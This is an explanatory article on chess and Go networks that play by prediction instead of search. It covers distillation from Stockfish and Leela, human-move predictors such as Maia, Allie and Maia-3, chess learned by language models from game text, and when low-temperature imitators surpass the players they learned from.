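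Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF on a fixed set of games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself. That network had about 100 million parameters and searched 600 *nodes*, or positions in its search tree, before each move. Leela-CF learned its policy from these searches and its values from the game results.

Leela-CF has a more specialised design than the DeepMind network and receives the previous seven positions as well as the current one, so its lead doesn't show that visit counts are better labels than Stockfish's action-values. In tests with networks of about 4 million parameters, Monroe and colleagues found that their way of representing the board's geometry added 83 points compared with a basic one. That gain is as large as the policy player's whole lead, although it could be different at full size.

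They also tried training on games from Leela versions that used different kinds of network. Students trained on games by a convolutional network, an older design that builds up a representation of the board from neighbouring squares, were virtually as strong as those trained on games by a transformer. They concluded that the oracle's strength matters far more than the type of network it uses. They describe these experiments as initial and give no figures. The finding directly supports the claim about network type, but it doesn't measure how much a stronger oracle helps.

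Ruoss and colleagues varied how long Stockfish searched for each evaluation and found almost no effect. They trained a separate 9M-parameter network on labels from searches of 50, 100, 200 and 500 milliseconds, and puzzle accuracy was 84.0, 85.4, 84.3 and 83.3 percent, respectively. This is probably because such a small network could not accurately reproduce even the labels from the shorter searches. Longer searches may help only when the network can predict evaluations accurately enough to benefit from better labels.

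The choice of target can weaken the oracle that supplies the labels. To get a value for every legal move, including the terrible ones, the researchers had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each, and it played at 2711 under that limit. When it had 1.5 seconds for the whole position, about the same total time, and could divide that time freely among the moves, it reached 2935, which is 224 points higher.

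### Where the planning was done

Leela's training games contain more search than the 8,864 days (about 24 years) of Stockfish analysis behind the DeepMind network's labels. Monroe and Chalmers trained a predecessor of Leela-CF on 500 million games of roughly 200 positions each, also played at 600 nodes per move. If every move received its full search, the total is about 60 trillion nodes. Even Braun's much smaller project, which trained a chess network from scratch in two and a half days on one computer with eight graphics processors, used an estimated 100 billion simulations.

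These totals leave out earlier rounds of planning. Stockfish's evaluator is a neural network that learned from the evaluations of an older Stockfish, which used rules of thumb people had devised. The Leela network that played the training games had learned from previous searches.

Critics therefore argue that "without search" applies only during play. *Distilling Stockfish into a Transformer* (2024), a blog post, endorses the objection that labelling positions with Stockfish directly uses its tree search. The objection is correct about where the strength came from, and Ruoss and colleagues largely accept it by using the term "amortized planning". The results do not show that a network can learn to play strongly from data produced without a planner.

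But the objection does not explain how the network plays well in positions that Stockfish never searched. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter network on Stockfish's action-values and checked the positions that arose in its test games. About 10 percent were in the training data, and almost none of those between moves 20 and 50 were. The network still played about as well as Ruoss and colleagues' model.

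Anthony and colleagues suggest that search finds strong sequences of moves from one position, and the network generalises from them to other positions. On this account the network contributes something that the search did not, because Stockfish's analysis of one position does not by itself show how to play another. This supports the claim that a predictor can copy a planner's play, but it does not settle whether the predictor itself plans internally.

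AlphaZero and Leela learned from self-play, starting with random networks and no examples of human play, so the planner need not be an outside expert. The exact rules of chess and the true result of every finished game corrected their searches, but a network that only imitates has neither.

### What search adds to the same network

If the networks had fully absorbed the searches they learned from, searching again during play would gain little. In the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, it gained a great deal. They tested AlphaZero and Leela with and without a search of 400 simulations, and also measured puzzle accuracy:

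| Player | Policy only | Values only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, puzzles | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Search added 440 Elo points to Leela's value-based play and 566 to its policy. For AlphaZero, the gains were 478 and 693. Even with the smallest of these gains, the version with search would be expected to score about 93 percent against the version without it. Both versions use the same network, so differences in training or design can't explain the gap.

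Leela's policy was almost exactly as strong as the 270M network, at 2292 against 2299. With 400 simulations, Leela finished 147 points above the Stockfish oracle that had taught the 270M network. A modest search was therefore enough to lift a player of the student's strength past the student's teacher. (Ruoss and colleagues list this Leela network as convolutional, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes it as a 15-layer transformer, so it may be closer in design to the DeepMind network than their comparison implies.)

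Braun measured the effect over a much wider range, with a network of only 6.3 million parameters. The ratings come from matches against limited versions of Stockfish 13 and are not comparable with those above.

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1658 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

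The first hundred searches add more than all the later ones combined. By the end of training, the network was learning from searches of 800 visits, which should play at around 2900 according to the table, but its policy alone was more than 1,000 points weaker. The network is tiny, and its policy player doesn't use the values it also learned, so other networks may retain much more of the search's strength.

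Schultz and colleagues found a smaller gain from search. Their network's rating rose from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000. (They used yet another rating scale, which puts Ruoss and colleagues' model at 2926.) Even without search, the network compared the values of all legal moves, and it had learned those values from Stockfish's searches, so the first few simulations may have repeated work that training had already captured. Differences between the rating scales could also explain some of the contrast.

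The researchers also trained a version that writes out a tree of moves and replies as text before it chooses a move. Its play improved as the tree grew. In one position, its initial evaluations favoured the wrong move, but it found the only winning one after following its three best lines one step further. This network does search, since it examines replies explicitly, and it learned to do so from trees that the researchers had built with the help of engines such as Stockfish. But the example shows that the network's own evaluations of the next positions were enough to correct its first choice.

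Better prediction also strengthens play when combined with search. Monroe and colleagues replaced a convolutional network in the full Leela engine with Leela-CF, a network of similar size. With search running in both versions, the Leela-CF version was 105 to 112 points stronger at all three time limits they tried.

### The oracle as a ceiling

Ruoss and colleagues wrote, in a statement on the social impact of their work, that their method is unlikely to do much better than its oracle, Stockfish. They offered this as a reason to expect few surprises from the method, and did not test it. Training rewards the network for agreeing with Stockfish even when Stockfish is wrong, so the labels cannot teach it to correct a mistake that Stockfish makes consistently.

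In principle, a student network could play slightly better than its teacher, because the teacher's random mistakes can average out across similar positions. The 270M network is far from this, with a rating 412 points below Stockfish's.

In Hex, a network trained to imitate a tree search did catch up with it. Anthony and colleagues had the search label another 300,000 positions, most of them reached through the network's own play. The resulting network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the tree search. That is 54 percent, too close to half to show that the network was better. The tree search was also weak by chess standards, because it judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game.

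Monroe and colleagues report that Leela-CF surpassed the network that generated its training games. This is consistent with the ceiling, because the oracle was that network together with its 600-node search, and that combination is much harder to surpass than the network alone.

A network trained to imitate a search can make that search stronger by guiding it. When Anthony and colleagues used their Hex network to guide the tree search, it won 97 percent of games against the original search, a lead of about 600 Elo points. The original search with twice as many simulations won only 56 percent. Training on the improved search can then produce a better network, which improves the search again. AlphaZero and Leela gain their strength by repeating this cycle.

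The cycle works only while the search chooses better moves than the network does alone. If Leela's policy ever matched its search, training on more games would barely improve its choice of moves. The gap of several hundred points thus exists partly because the network imitates the search imperfectly, but it is also part of what allows the next network to improve. The DeepMind network had no such cycle, because Stockfish labelled its positions once and the labels did not improve as the network did.

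## Models trained to predict human moves

The DeepMind and Leela networks learned from engines, which search before they judge a position. Human players also plan ahead, but less consistently. A club player may calculate three moves ahead in one position and play the next move out of habit, and the game record shows only the moves. A network trained on such records has to predict moves made out of habit or oversight as well as those that were planned.

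### Early results in Go

In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. By 2014 the best Go programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search, and programs that only predicted experts' moves had played badly. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) gave two reasons why good prediction might not produce good play. First, mistakes by either side lead to positions that experts rarely reach, so the training data don't cover them. Second, a program that finds the expert's move half the time will still lose if its other moves are terrible.

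Their own networks nevertheless played fairly well. The networks predicted 41.1 percent of the moves in professional games and 44.4 percent in online games between strong players. Without any search, they won 85 to 91 percent of their games against GNU Go, a traditional program, and 12 to 14 percent against Fuego, a stronger program that used tree search.

In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a 12-layer network that predicted 55.2 percent of moves. This was about as many as Huang, a 6-dan player, who predicted 52 percent on a sample of positions. The network beat GNU Go in 97.2 percent of games. Among the networks in the paper, those that predicted moves more accurately also played better. The smallest had an accuracy of 37.5 percent and won only 3.4 percent of its games.

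But how accuracy relates to strength depends on the network's design. A small network trained by Clark and Storkey had an accuracy of 36.8 percent and still won 67 to 71 percent of its games against GNU Go. The two groups used different collections of games, so the comparison is rough. Clark and Storkey thought their networks played well partly because the input left out the previous moves. Experts often reply close to the last stone, so a predictor that sees the last stone can score well without learning much about the position.

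### Nine networks for nine levels of skill

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built a family of chess networks called Maia. They used the same kind of network as Leela but trained it on Lichess games between people. Each of the nine networks learned to predict the moves of players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999, using 12 million games from that band. The same number of self-play games is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength.

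The researchers tested every network on 10,000 other games from each band. They skipped the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. Maia's move-matching accuracy ranged from 46 percent, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, to almost 53 percent. Stockfish, limited to various search depths, matched 33 to 41 percent of the moves, and the best version of Leela matched 46 percent, the same as Maia's lowest result.

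Engines predict human moves poorly because they choose the move most likely to win, and people often play something else. Even a person who plays well may differ from the engine, because when several moves are almost equally good, the engine picks the one it rates slightly higher and the person picks the most familiar.

Weakening Stockfish made it worse at predicting human moves at almost every skill level, even though its strongest versions play far better than the people they were predicting. It matched 41.1 percent of the moves of 1900-rated players when it looked 15 plies ahead, but only 35.4 percent when it looked 5 plies ahead. A shallow search presumably makes different mistakes than people do. Maia matched both the good moves and the blunders of human players more often than Leela did.

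Each Maia network also predicted moves best for players rated close to its own band, whereas every version of Stockfish did best on the strongest players. Any two of the nine Maia networks chose the same move in at least 65 percent of positions, while the strongest Leela and the deepest Stockfish agreed in only 47 percent. Players 800 rating points apart therefore seem to play more alike than two superhuman engines do.

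Adding a small tree search of 10 simulations lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The rook ending shows how this can happen. Suppose most players rated 1100 would take the pawn on d5. A network that predicts their moves accurately ranks the capture first. A search that looks one reply ahead finds that the capture allows checkmate and chooses h3 instead, which is a better move but not the one most of these players would make.

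### From Maia to Maia-3

Three later systems each cover the whole range of skill with one network. Researchers have compared them on a test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, assembled by the developers of Allie, the second system. The figure for Maia uses whichever of its nine networks is closest to the player's rating.

| System | Year | Parameters | Sees earlier moves or positions | Accuracy |
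|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 2020 | nine networks | see below | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | 2024 | 355 million | Yes | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 79 million | Yes | 57.1% |

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) wanted predictions that change smoothly as players improve. The nine separate Maia networks could predict that players find the right move at one level, miss it at the next and find it again at the level after that. Maia-2 takes both players' ratings as input, because people may play differently against stronger opponents. It has a learned code for each 100-point rating band between 1000 and 2000, plus one for ratings below that range and one for ratings above it. The probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27 percent of a sample of positions, compared with 1 percent for the original Maia networks.

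Maia-2's result on the shared test set probably understates its quality. Tang and colleagues trained it on rapid games, which give players more time than blitz. On their own test set, it reached 53.3 percent accuracy, almost two percentage points above the best single Maia network.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie like a language model. It reads a game as a sequence of moves, with the ratings at the start, and predicts the next one. They trained it on 91 million blitz games. Instead of separate codes for each band, Allie learned one code for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and blends them. For a player rated k, the share of the weak code is

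γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A player rated 1500 is therefore represented by a blend of 60 percent of the weak code and 40 percent of the strong one. This lets the network learn about a 1510-rated player from games by players rated 1490 or 1530. Allie also predicts how long the person will think and who will win. It learned to resign too, and did so in 86 percent of the positions where the human player resigned and 0.1 percent of the others.

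Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues published in May 2026, has the same basic design as Leela-CF. It blends two rating codes, as Allie does, and its input is the current position and the seven before it.

Past positions help models predict human moves, even though the best move hardly ever depends on them. Apart from a few rules, such as those on castling and repetition, the current board contains everything a perfect player needs. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the previous 12 plies raised Maia's accuracy by about 3 percentage points, although Monroe and colleagues list Maia as a system without history. Tang and colleagues later left past positions out of Maia-2, both because a perfect player rarely needs them and because they thought the past had little influence on people. In a 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, seven past positions raised accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 percent,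 and 31 past positions brought no further gain.

Most of this gain came in games between weaker players. Monroe and colleagues think earlier positions help by providing information about the player. A person who has spent three moves preparing an attack will probably continue it, even if the opponent has just made it pointless. So some of the progress in the table comes from knowing more about the players, which doesn't require a better understanding of chess.

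### How much of a move is unpredictable

After six years of work, the best system still fails to predict 43 percent of human moves, partly because people choose different moves in the same position. In the rook ending, where half of all club players choose h3, a perfect predictor given only the position and the ratings will be right half the time. The highest possible accuracy is the share of players who make the most popular move, averaged over all positions.

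Accuracy also measures only whether the model's top choice matches the move played. In the rook ending, the faithful network and the overconfident one both rank h3 first, so both score 50 percent, although their log losses differ. For the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, the log loss works out to 2.0 bits per move, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely moves.

Monroe and colleagues distinguish error that a better model could remove from error that no model could remove with the same information. They believe weaker players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so accuracy levels off at around 50 percent. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out. In line with this, enlarging the network helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones. At very high ratings, Maia-3 was up to 5 percentage points more accurate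 than any earlier system that did not search. *UniMaia* (2026), which presents a chess model that users steer with written descriptions of the players, also reports that accuracy generally rises with rating and attributes this to stronger players' consistency.

Overall accuracy also seems to be nearing a limit. Maia-3's accuracy rose from 55.4 percent with 5 million parameters to 56.6 percent with 23 million and 57.1 percent with 79 million. But nobody has measured the limit directly, and the slowdown could instead come from the limits of this particular method.

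The limit also depends on what information the predictor has. Moves that had looked random became more predictable when the predictor also had past positions. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a network further on one person's games improved its predictions of that person's moves. Some of the apparent randomness in human play is therefore individual habit, which a rating does not capture. Fatigue, distraction and mouse slips, which are not recorded with the moves, probably account for some of the rest.

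### A better copy of a 1500-rated player

If a network predicted 1500-rated players perfectly and drew its moves from the predicted probabilities, it would play at about 1500. Improving the prediction would not make it stronger, because the training objective rewards it for predicting common blunders at the rate players make them. The main difference is that the DeepMind network learned to predict labels that distinguished good moves from bad ones and marked every blunder as bad.

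Several versions of Allie played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess in a test of how closely it imitates human play. One version was set to its opponent's rating and sampled moves from its policy at a temperature of 1. Against players rated about 1100, its performance rating was 1134, and it was roughly evenly matched with opponents up to about 2100. Against players rated about 2500, however, its performance rating was only 2136, and it scored 11 percent against those above 2400.

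Sampling moves from the policy explains some, but not most, of this shortfall. A second version always played the most probable move for a player rated 2500. It performed at 2260 against the 2500-rated players and still lost three-quarters of its games against those above 2400. It also performed at 1799 against players rated 1100, so it was no longer a copy of them. The developers noticed that the versions without search lost pieces in ways that strong players don't.

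These results support the claim that a predictor can copy the players it learned from, but only up to a certain level. One possible cause of the shortfall is that strong players punish errors that weaker ones overlook, so a network that is equally imperfect at every level will lose more points at the top. Another is that strong players calculate more, and a single forward pass may not reproduce the results of their calculations. Adding search to the network could help distinguish these explanations. If the network lacks calculation, search should improve its predictions of strong players' moves as well as its playing strength.

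### Adding search to a model of people

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) carried out this test with the original Maia networks. The formula that guides Monte Carlo tree search multiplies the policy's probability for each move by a constant, c, which was 1.5 in the earlier example. They varied c to control how much the human-trained policy influences the search. With a large c, the search stays close to what people would play, while with a small c it follows the values and departs from human play.

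The researchers ran 50 simulations per move at five settings of c and measured how often the most-visited move matched the human one. Each network predicted players from its own band:

| Setting | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| c = 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| c = 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| c = 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| c = 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
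| c = 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% |

The bottom row shows the loss of accuracy that Maia's developers had reported, so that loss probably came from a search that gave too little weight to the policy. At better settings, search improves prediction accuracy by up to 0.2 percentage points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. The best value of c also falls as the players get stronger, which means that predictions for stronger players should give more weight to calculated values. Both patterns would be expected if stronger players calculate more and the network alone misses part of the result of that calculation. In Go, the same method raised accuracy on professional games from 57.8 to 58.5 percent.

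Search improved strength much more than accuracy, which rose by about one percentage point. With several of the settings that improved its predictions, Maia 1900 also won most of its games against the network without search, in some cases more than 90 percent. A score of 90 percent corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points. Jacob and colleagues did not test the search against people, but they argued that it should bring Maia 1900 closer to the level of the players it imitates. The network alone played hundreds of Elo points below that level.

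Allie's developers tested it against people. Adding a search of 50 simulations per move raised its performance rating against 2500-rated opponents from 2136 to 2318. The search was guided by Allie's policy and its predictions of game results, both learned only from human games. An *adaptive* search, which also averaged 50 simulations per move but ran more of them in positions where Allie predicted that a person would think for longer, raised the rating to 2528. Against 1100-rated players, this version had a performance rating of 1196, so it remained a reasonable match for beginners.

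The adaptive search's 210-point advantage over the fixed one may be partly luck. If the 7,483 games were spread evenly over five systems and eight rating groups, each estimate would rest on fewer than 200 games and have a margin of error of roughly 50 points either way. The gain of almost 400 points over play without search is too large for luck to explain. A Lichess rating of 2500 puts a player in the top 0.4 percent on the site.

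Despite this improvement, overall accuracy rose only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent. A player 400 points weaker would also make most of the moves in a game, and the result depends on a few positions where the obvious move is wrong. So a model can nearly match the best known accuracy and still lack most of what separates an expert from a grandmaster. For players above 2300, the adaptive search did predict moves better than the policy alone, consistent with the pattern Jacob and colleagues found.

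Maia-3 complicates the argument that calculation is missing, because with a single forward pass it predicts strong players' moves better than Allie does even with search. Either a better network can learn more of the results of calculation, or Maia-3 has learned more about which strong moves look natural. Games against people rated 2500 would help decide between these explanations, because predicting more moves correctly does not guarantee better play in critical positions.

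### Chess learned from text

Maia and Maia-3 take the board position as input, and Allie has a dedicated symbol for each possible move. Some language models have learned chess only from game records written as ordinary text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The best-known example is GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini tested it that month and found its ability very surprising, since OpenAI had designed it to write English. Carlini, a casual player, lost to it. OpenAI's larger GPT-4 could not finish a game without making illegal moves.

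Ruoss and colleagues measured a Lichess rating of 1755 for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Its puzzle accuracy was 66.5 percent, compared with 95.4 percent for their own largest network. However, it predicted human moves better than Maia or Maia-2, matching 53.7 percent of them on the shared test set. Allie's developers warn against reading much into this comparison, because the model is enormous and may have been trained on far more chess than theirs. OpenAI has said that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated above 1800, but it has not said what GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on.

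The ability also depended on how users presented the game. Willison (2024), a software developer, summarised experiments by the blogger Dynomight in which other language models of the time played terribly. Dynomight suspected that the chat format was the cause. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continues whatever text it is given, so it responds to a game record with the next move, while a chat model treats the record as a message from a user. With the right prompts, including three worked examples, the chat model GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, so it already had knowledge that it did not show in ordinary chats.

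In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter network to predict the text of 16 million Lichess games one character at a time, without giving it the rules or a board. It learned to make legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and scored 64 percent against the weakest level of Stockfish, which plays at a rating of around 1300. In a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network was not repeating games from memory.

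To test whether the network represents the board, Karvonen trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a fact from a network's internal signals. The probes identified the contents of a square correctly 99.6 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for probes on an untrained network. Karvonen then altered the signals to erase a piece that the network was about to move, leaving the text of the game unchanged. After the change, 92 percent of the network's moves were legal on the board without that piece, compared with 41 percent before. So the network uses its internal board to choose moves. These results are evidence that it represents the current position, which planning requires, but they do not show that it looks ahead to future ones.

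### Skill as a hidden variable

The game texts did not include the players' ratings, but a good predictor needs to estimate them. Suppose that in the rook ending 40 percent of players rated 1200 would take the pawn, and only 2 percent of those rated 2000. A predictor that assigns equal probability to the two ratings should give the capture a probability of 21 percent. Now suppose White has already made a blunder that is four times as common among players rated 1200. The odds that White is rated 1200 rather than 2000 become four to one, and the capture's probability rises to about 32 percent. A predictor thus reduces its log loss by assigning a higher probability to blunders by a player who has already made one.

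Karvonen found that the network does estimate skill. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with an accuracy of 90.5 percent, compared with 69.3 percent for an untrained network. Karvonen then averaged the network's internal signals over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the signals during play should make the network predict a stronger player, and subtracting it should make it predict a weaker one. These are its scores against Stockfish's weakest level, over 5,000 games for each figure:

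| Start of the game | Skill signal lowered | Unchanged | Skill signal raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

In normal games, raising the signal added only about 20 Elo points. Karvonen suggests that the network was already imitating players better than itself, so it had little unused ability. In games that began with 20 random moves, raising the signal added about 230 points. Random moves resemble those of very weak players, and the skill probe classified 99.4 percent of these games as low-skill. The network had apparently been predicting bad moves because they were likely to come next, although it could find better ones.

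The random openings also handicap the network because some of the positions are already lost and most are unfamiliar. This may be why its score stayed well below 69.6 percent even with the skill signal raised. But unfamiliarity can't explain why changing only that signal recovered so much. The network could play better than its normal output showed, because its training rewarded it for playing as well as the people in the record seemed to play.

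Telling a network whom to imitate can have a similar effect. The Go network of Maddison and colleagues received the player's rank as an input. It won 49.2 percent of games against a fixed opponent with the rank set to 1 dan, and 67.9 percent with it set to 9 dan. This method works only if the network has learned to use the information. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes a language model trained on chess games and writing about chess. The quality of its moves hardly changed when the prompt stated a different rating.

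### Language models in 2026

Most leading language models are now trained with reinforcement learning after they learn to predict text, and they write out their reasoning before they answer, so their chess results no longer test prediction alone. The early reasoning models were still weak. Of the models that *LLM CHESS* (2025) evaluated, only OpenAI's o3 beat 611, the average rating on chess.com. In October 2026, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen) estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, and both companies have since released newer models. Such ratings depend heavily on the test, partly because an illegal move can lose a game.

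Their own system, QUEEN, reached a rating of 2697, but not by predicting human games. It connects a language model to a Leela network. In each round of training, QUEEN analysed the positions after its best candidate moves, combined the results into an explanation, and learned to produce that explanation directly. Seven rounds raised its rating by more than 900 points. The method resembles AlphaZero's cycle of search and training, but QUEEN learns from explanations instead of visit counts.

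In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict an engine's best moves, then used reinforcement learning to reward good answers. The model achieved strong results, but its written reasoning was often inconsistent with the move it chose. A language model that writes an analysis before it moves may therefore still be choosing the move by direct prediction. When they instead first trained the model to predict whole sequences of good moves, it performed about as well and its reasoning matched its moves.

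## When imitators at low temperature beat the players they imitate

Lowering the temperature removed the blunder in the rook ending, and it can improve play over whole games in the same way. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this lets an imitator outplay everyone it learned from, and tested the idea with chess models trained only on weaker players. (Edwin Zhang led this work. The Zhang who led the work on Allie is a different researcher.)

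### The averaging limit

Suppose the training data come from k players, and in position x player i chooses move y with probability f_i(y|x). Each training example pairs a position with the move of one player, picked at random. With unlimited data, the log loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, which are the players' average:

f̄(y|x) = [f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] / k

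Now give every move a reward, such as the chance of winning after it, and let R(f) be the average reward that a policy f earns over a set of test positions. A policy's expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by its probabilities, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

R(f̄) = [R(f_1) + … + R(f_k)] / k

R(f̄) ≤ the largest of R(f_1), …, R(f_k)

At a temperature of 1, the perfect imitator therefore cannot beat the best player, and it equals that player only if all the players are equally good.

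The proof assumes that in every position, each player is equally likely to have supplied the move. Zhang and colleagues point out that an imitator might beat its sources even at a temperature of 1 if some players supply more of the data in some positions than in others. Suppose player A finds the right move in 80 percent of openings and 40 percent of endgames, and player B does the reverse. Each averages 60 percent, and so does an imitator that learned equally from both. But if A supplied three quarters of the opening data and B three quarters of the endgame data, the imitator finds the right move 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 percent of the time in both openings and endgames.

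Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, turned this into a condition. With two players, the imitator can beat both only if

E[(r_A − r_B) × (g_A − g_B)] > 0

Here r_A and r_B are the players' expected rewards in a position, g_A and g_B are the shares of the data they supplied there, and E is the average over the test positions. In the example, the product is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 in both openings and endings. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because if A were the better player everywhere, no mixture with B could beat A.

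Chess players specialise in openings they know, but this doesn't help a perfect imitator that reads the whole game so far, as the text-based models do. Because such a model continually updates its estimate of who is playing, sampling moves from it is equivalent to picking one player at random before the game and playing every move as that player would, provided that the players all faced similar opponents. Its expected score is the average of the players' scores, so the limit holds for whole games as well as for single moves.

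### A vote among the players

If each player had one favourite move in each position, the averaged probabilities would be vote shares, and a program at a temperature near zero would play the move with the most votes. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, though a move can get the most votes without getting more than half of them.

*Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024), a blog post about the work, describes a thought experiment in which a beginner faces an opponent rated 1400 in an auditorium full of 1000-rated players. Before each move, everyone in the audience shouts a suggestion, and the beginner plays the loudest one. Each spectator would blunder a few times in a game, but rarely at the same moment as most of the others.

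The paper proves that if always playing the most probable move beats the best player, then sampling moves at any temperature below some threshold does too. Whether this condition holds depends on the players' mistakes, and the paper analyses two cases in which it certainly holds.

The simpler one has a single player, who picks a move at random some of the time and otherwise plays the best move. Suppose there are 30 legal moves, one of them best, and the player moves at random 60 percent of the time. The best move then has a probability of 40 + 2 = 42 percent, and each of the others has 2 percent. An imitator that draws from these probabilities is exactly as good as the player. At a temperature of 0.5 it plays the best move 94 percent of the time, and near zero it always does. Imitating one player is therefore enough to surpass that player if the mistakes are random, because lowering the temperature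 in effect takes a vote among the player's choices on different occasions.

The other case has several players with different strengths. Suppose five players each play perfectly in a different fifth of all positions and at random in the rest. In any position, one player votes for the best move and the other four vote at random, so the best move gets about 23 percent of the votes and each alternative about 3 percent. The best move therefore always wins the vote, even though each player finds it only about 23 percent of the time.

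Both results assume unlimited data and players who could be asked about any position. In real games, most positions after about move 15 occur only once, so there are no votes to count. The network must estimate how other players would have voted from what they did in similar positions. Zhang and colleagues support this step with a map of their network's internal signals, in which similar positions tend to lie close together. The map shows that the network groups positions sensibly, but we can learn little from it about whether the estimated votes are accurate.

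### Scattered errors and shared errors

Two groups of players can be equally good and still produce opposite votes. Suppose that in each group 40 percent of players find the right move in some position. In one group, the errors are scattered over twelve other moves, with 5 percent of players choosing each. In the other, 45 percent of players fall for the same tempting mistake and the remaining 15 percent are spread over three other moves. Lowering the temperature has these effects:

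| Temperature | Scattered errors: right move | Shared error: right move | Shared error: tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 43% | 55% |
| 0.25 | more than 99% | 38% | 62% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The vote is always right when errors are scattered but always wrong with the shared error, which makes the imitator worse than the players it learned from. In the shared-error case, lowering the temperature slightly raises the probability of the right move at first, because it removes the rare mistakes before it shifts most of the probability to the more popular wrong move.

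So whether a low temperature helps depends on how much of human error is shared, as a commenter said in objecting to the example of Galton's ox. Maia provides some evidence that players do share errors. It learned a distinctive 1100-rated style, and even when a person made a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be taken, it predicted the exact move more than 25 percent of the time. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, had thought human play might be just a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with weaker players blundering more often. In that case no network could have learned such a style, because random blunders can't be predicted.

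In the positions counted in that figure, the network's most probable move was the blunder itself, so a program playing at low temperature would have made it too. In the other positions, up to three quarters of the total, it would have played a different move, though not necessarily a good one. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, gives an example of a shared error in which the pawn move b6 is tempting but wrong. The Maia networks predict that people stop playing it at a rating of about 1500, so a vote among players below that level would keep the mistake.

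McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained networks to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that lower the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Given only the board, their best network was 67.7 percent accurate at predicting whether an individual player was about to blunder, where guessing would give 50 percent. For positions that many people had faced, it was 76.9 percent accurate at predicting whether more than a tenth of them had blundered. Some positions therefore lead many players to blunder, but much of the error is still hard to predict from the position, and a vote can remove that part.

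### Models trained only on weaker players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on the text of Lichess games from January to October 2023, excluding games by players rated above 1000 for one network, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The networks closely follow Karvonen's design, with the same size and training on game text alone. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

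At a temperature of 0.001, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1450 to 1500, higher than any player in their training data. The network limited to 1500 played at about its limit. At a temperature of 1, none of the three exceeded its limit, as the theory predicts.

The researchers then examined where the improvement came from. They took 100 games that the 1000-limited network had played against a weak version of Stockfish at a temperature of 0.001. For each of its moves, they drew 100 alternatives from the same network at a temperature of 1 and had full-strength Stockfish estimate the winning chances after every one. They repeated the comparison at 0.75:

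| Temperature | Average winning chances | Chose Stockfish's best move | Chose one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

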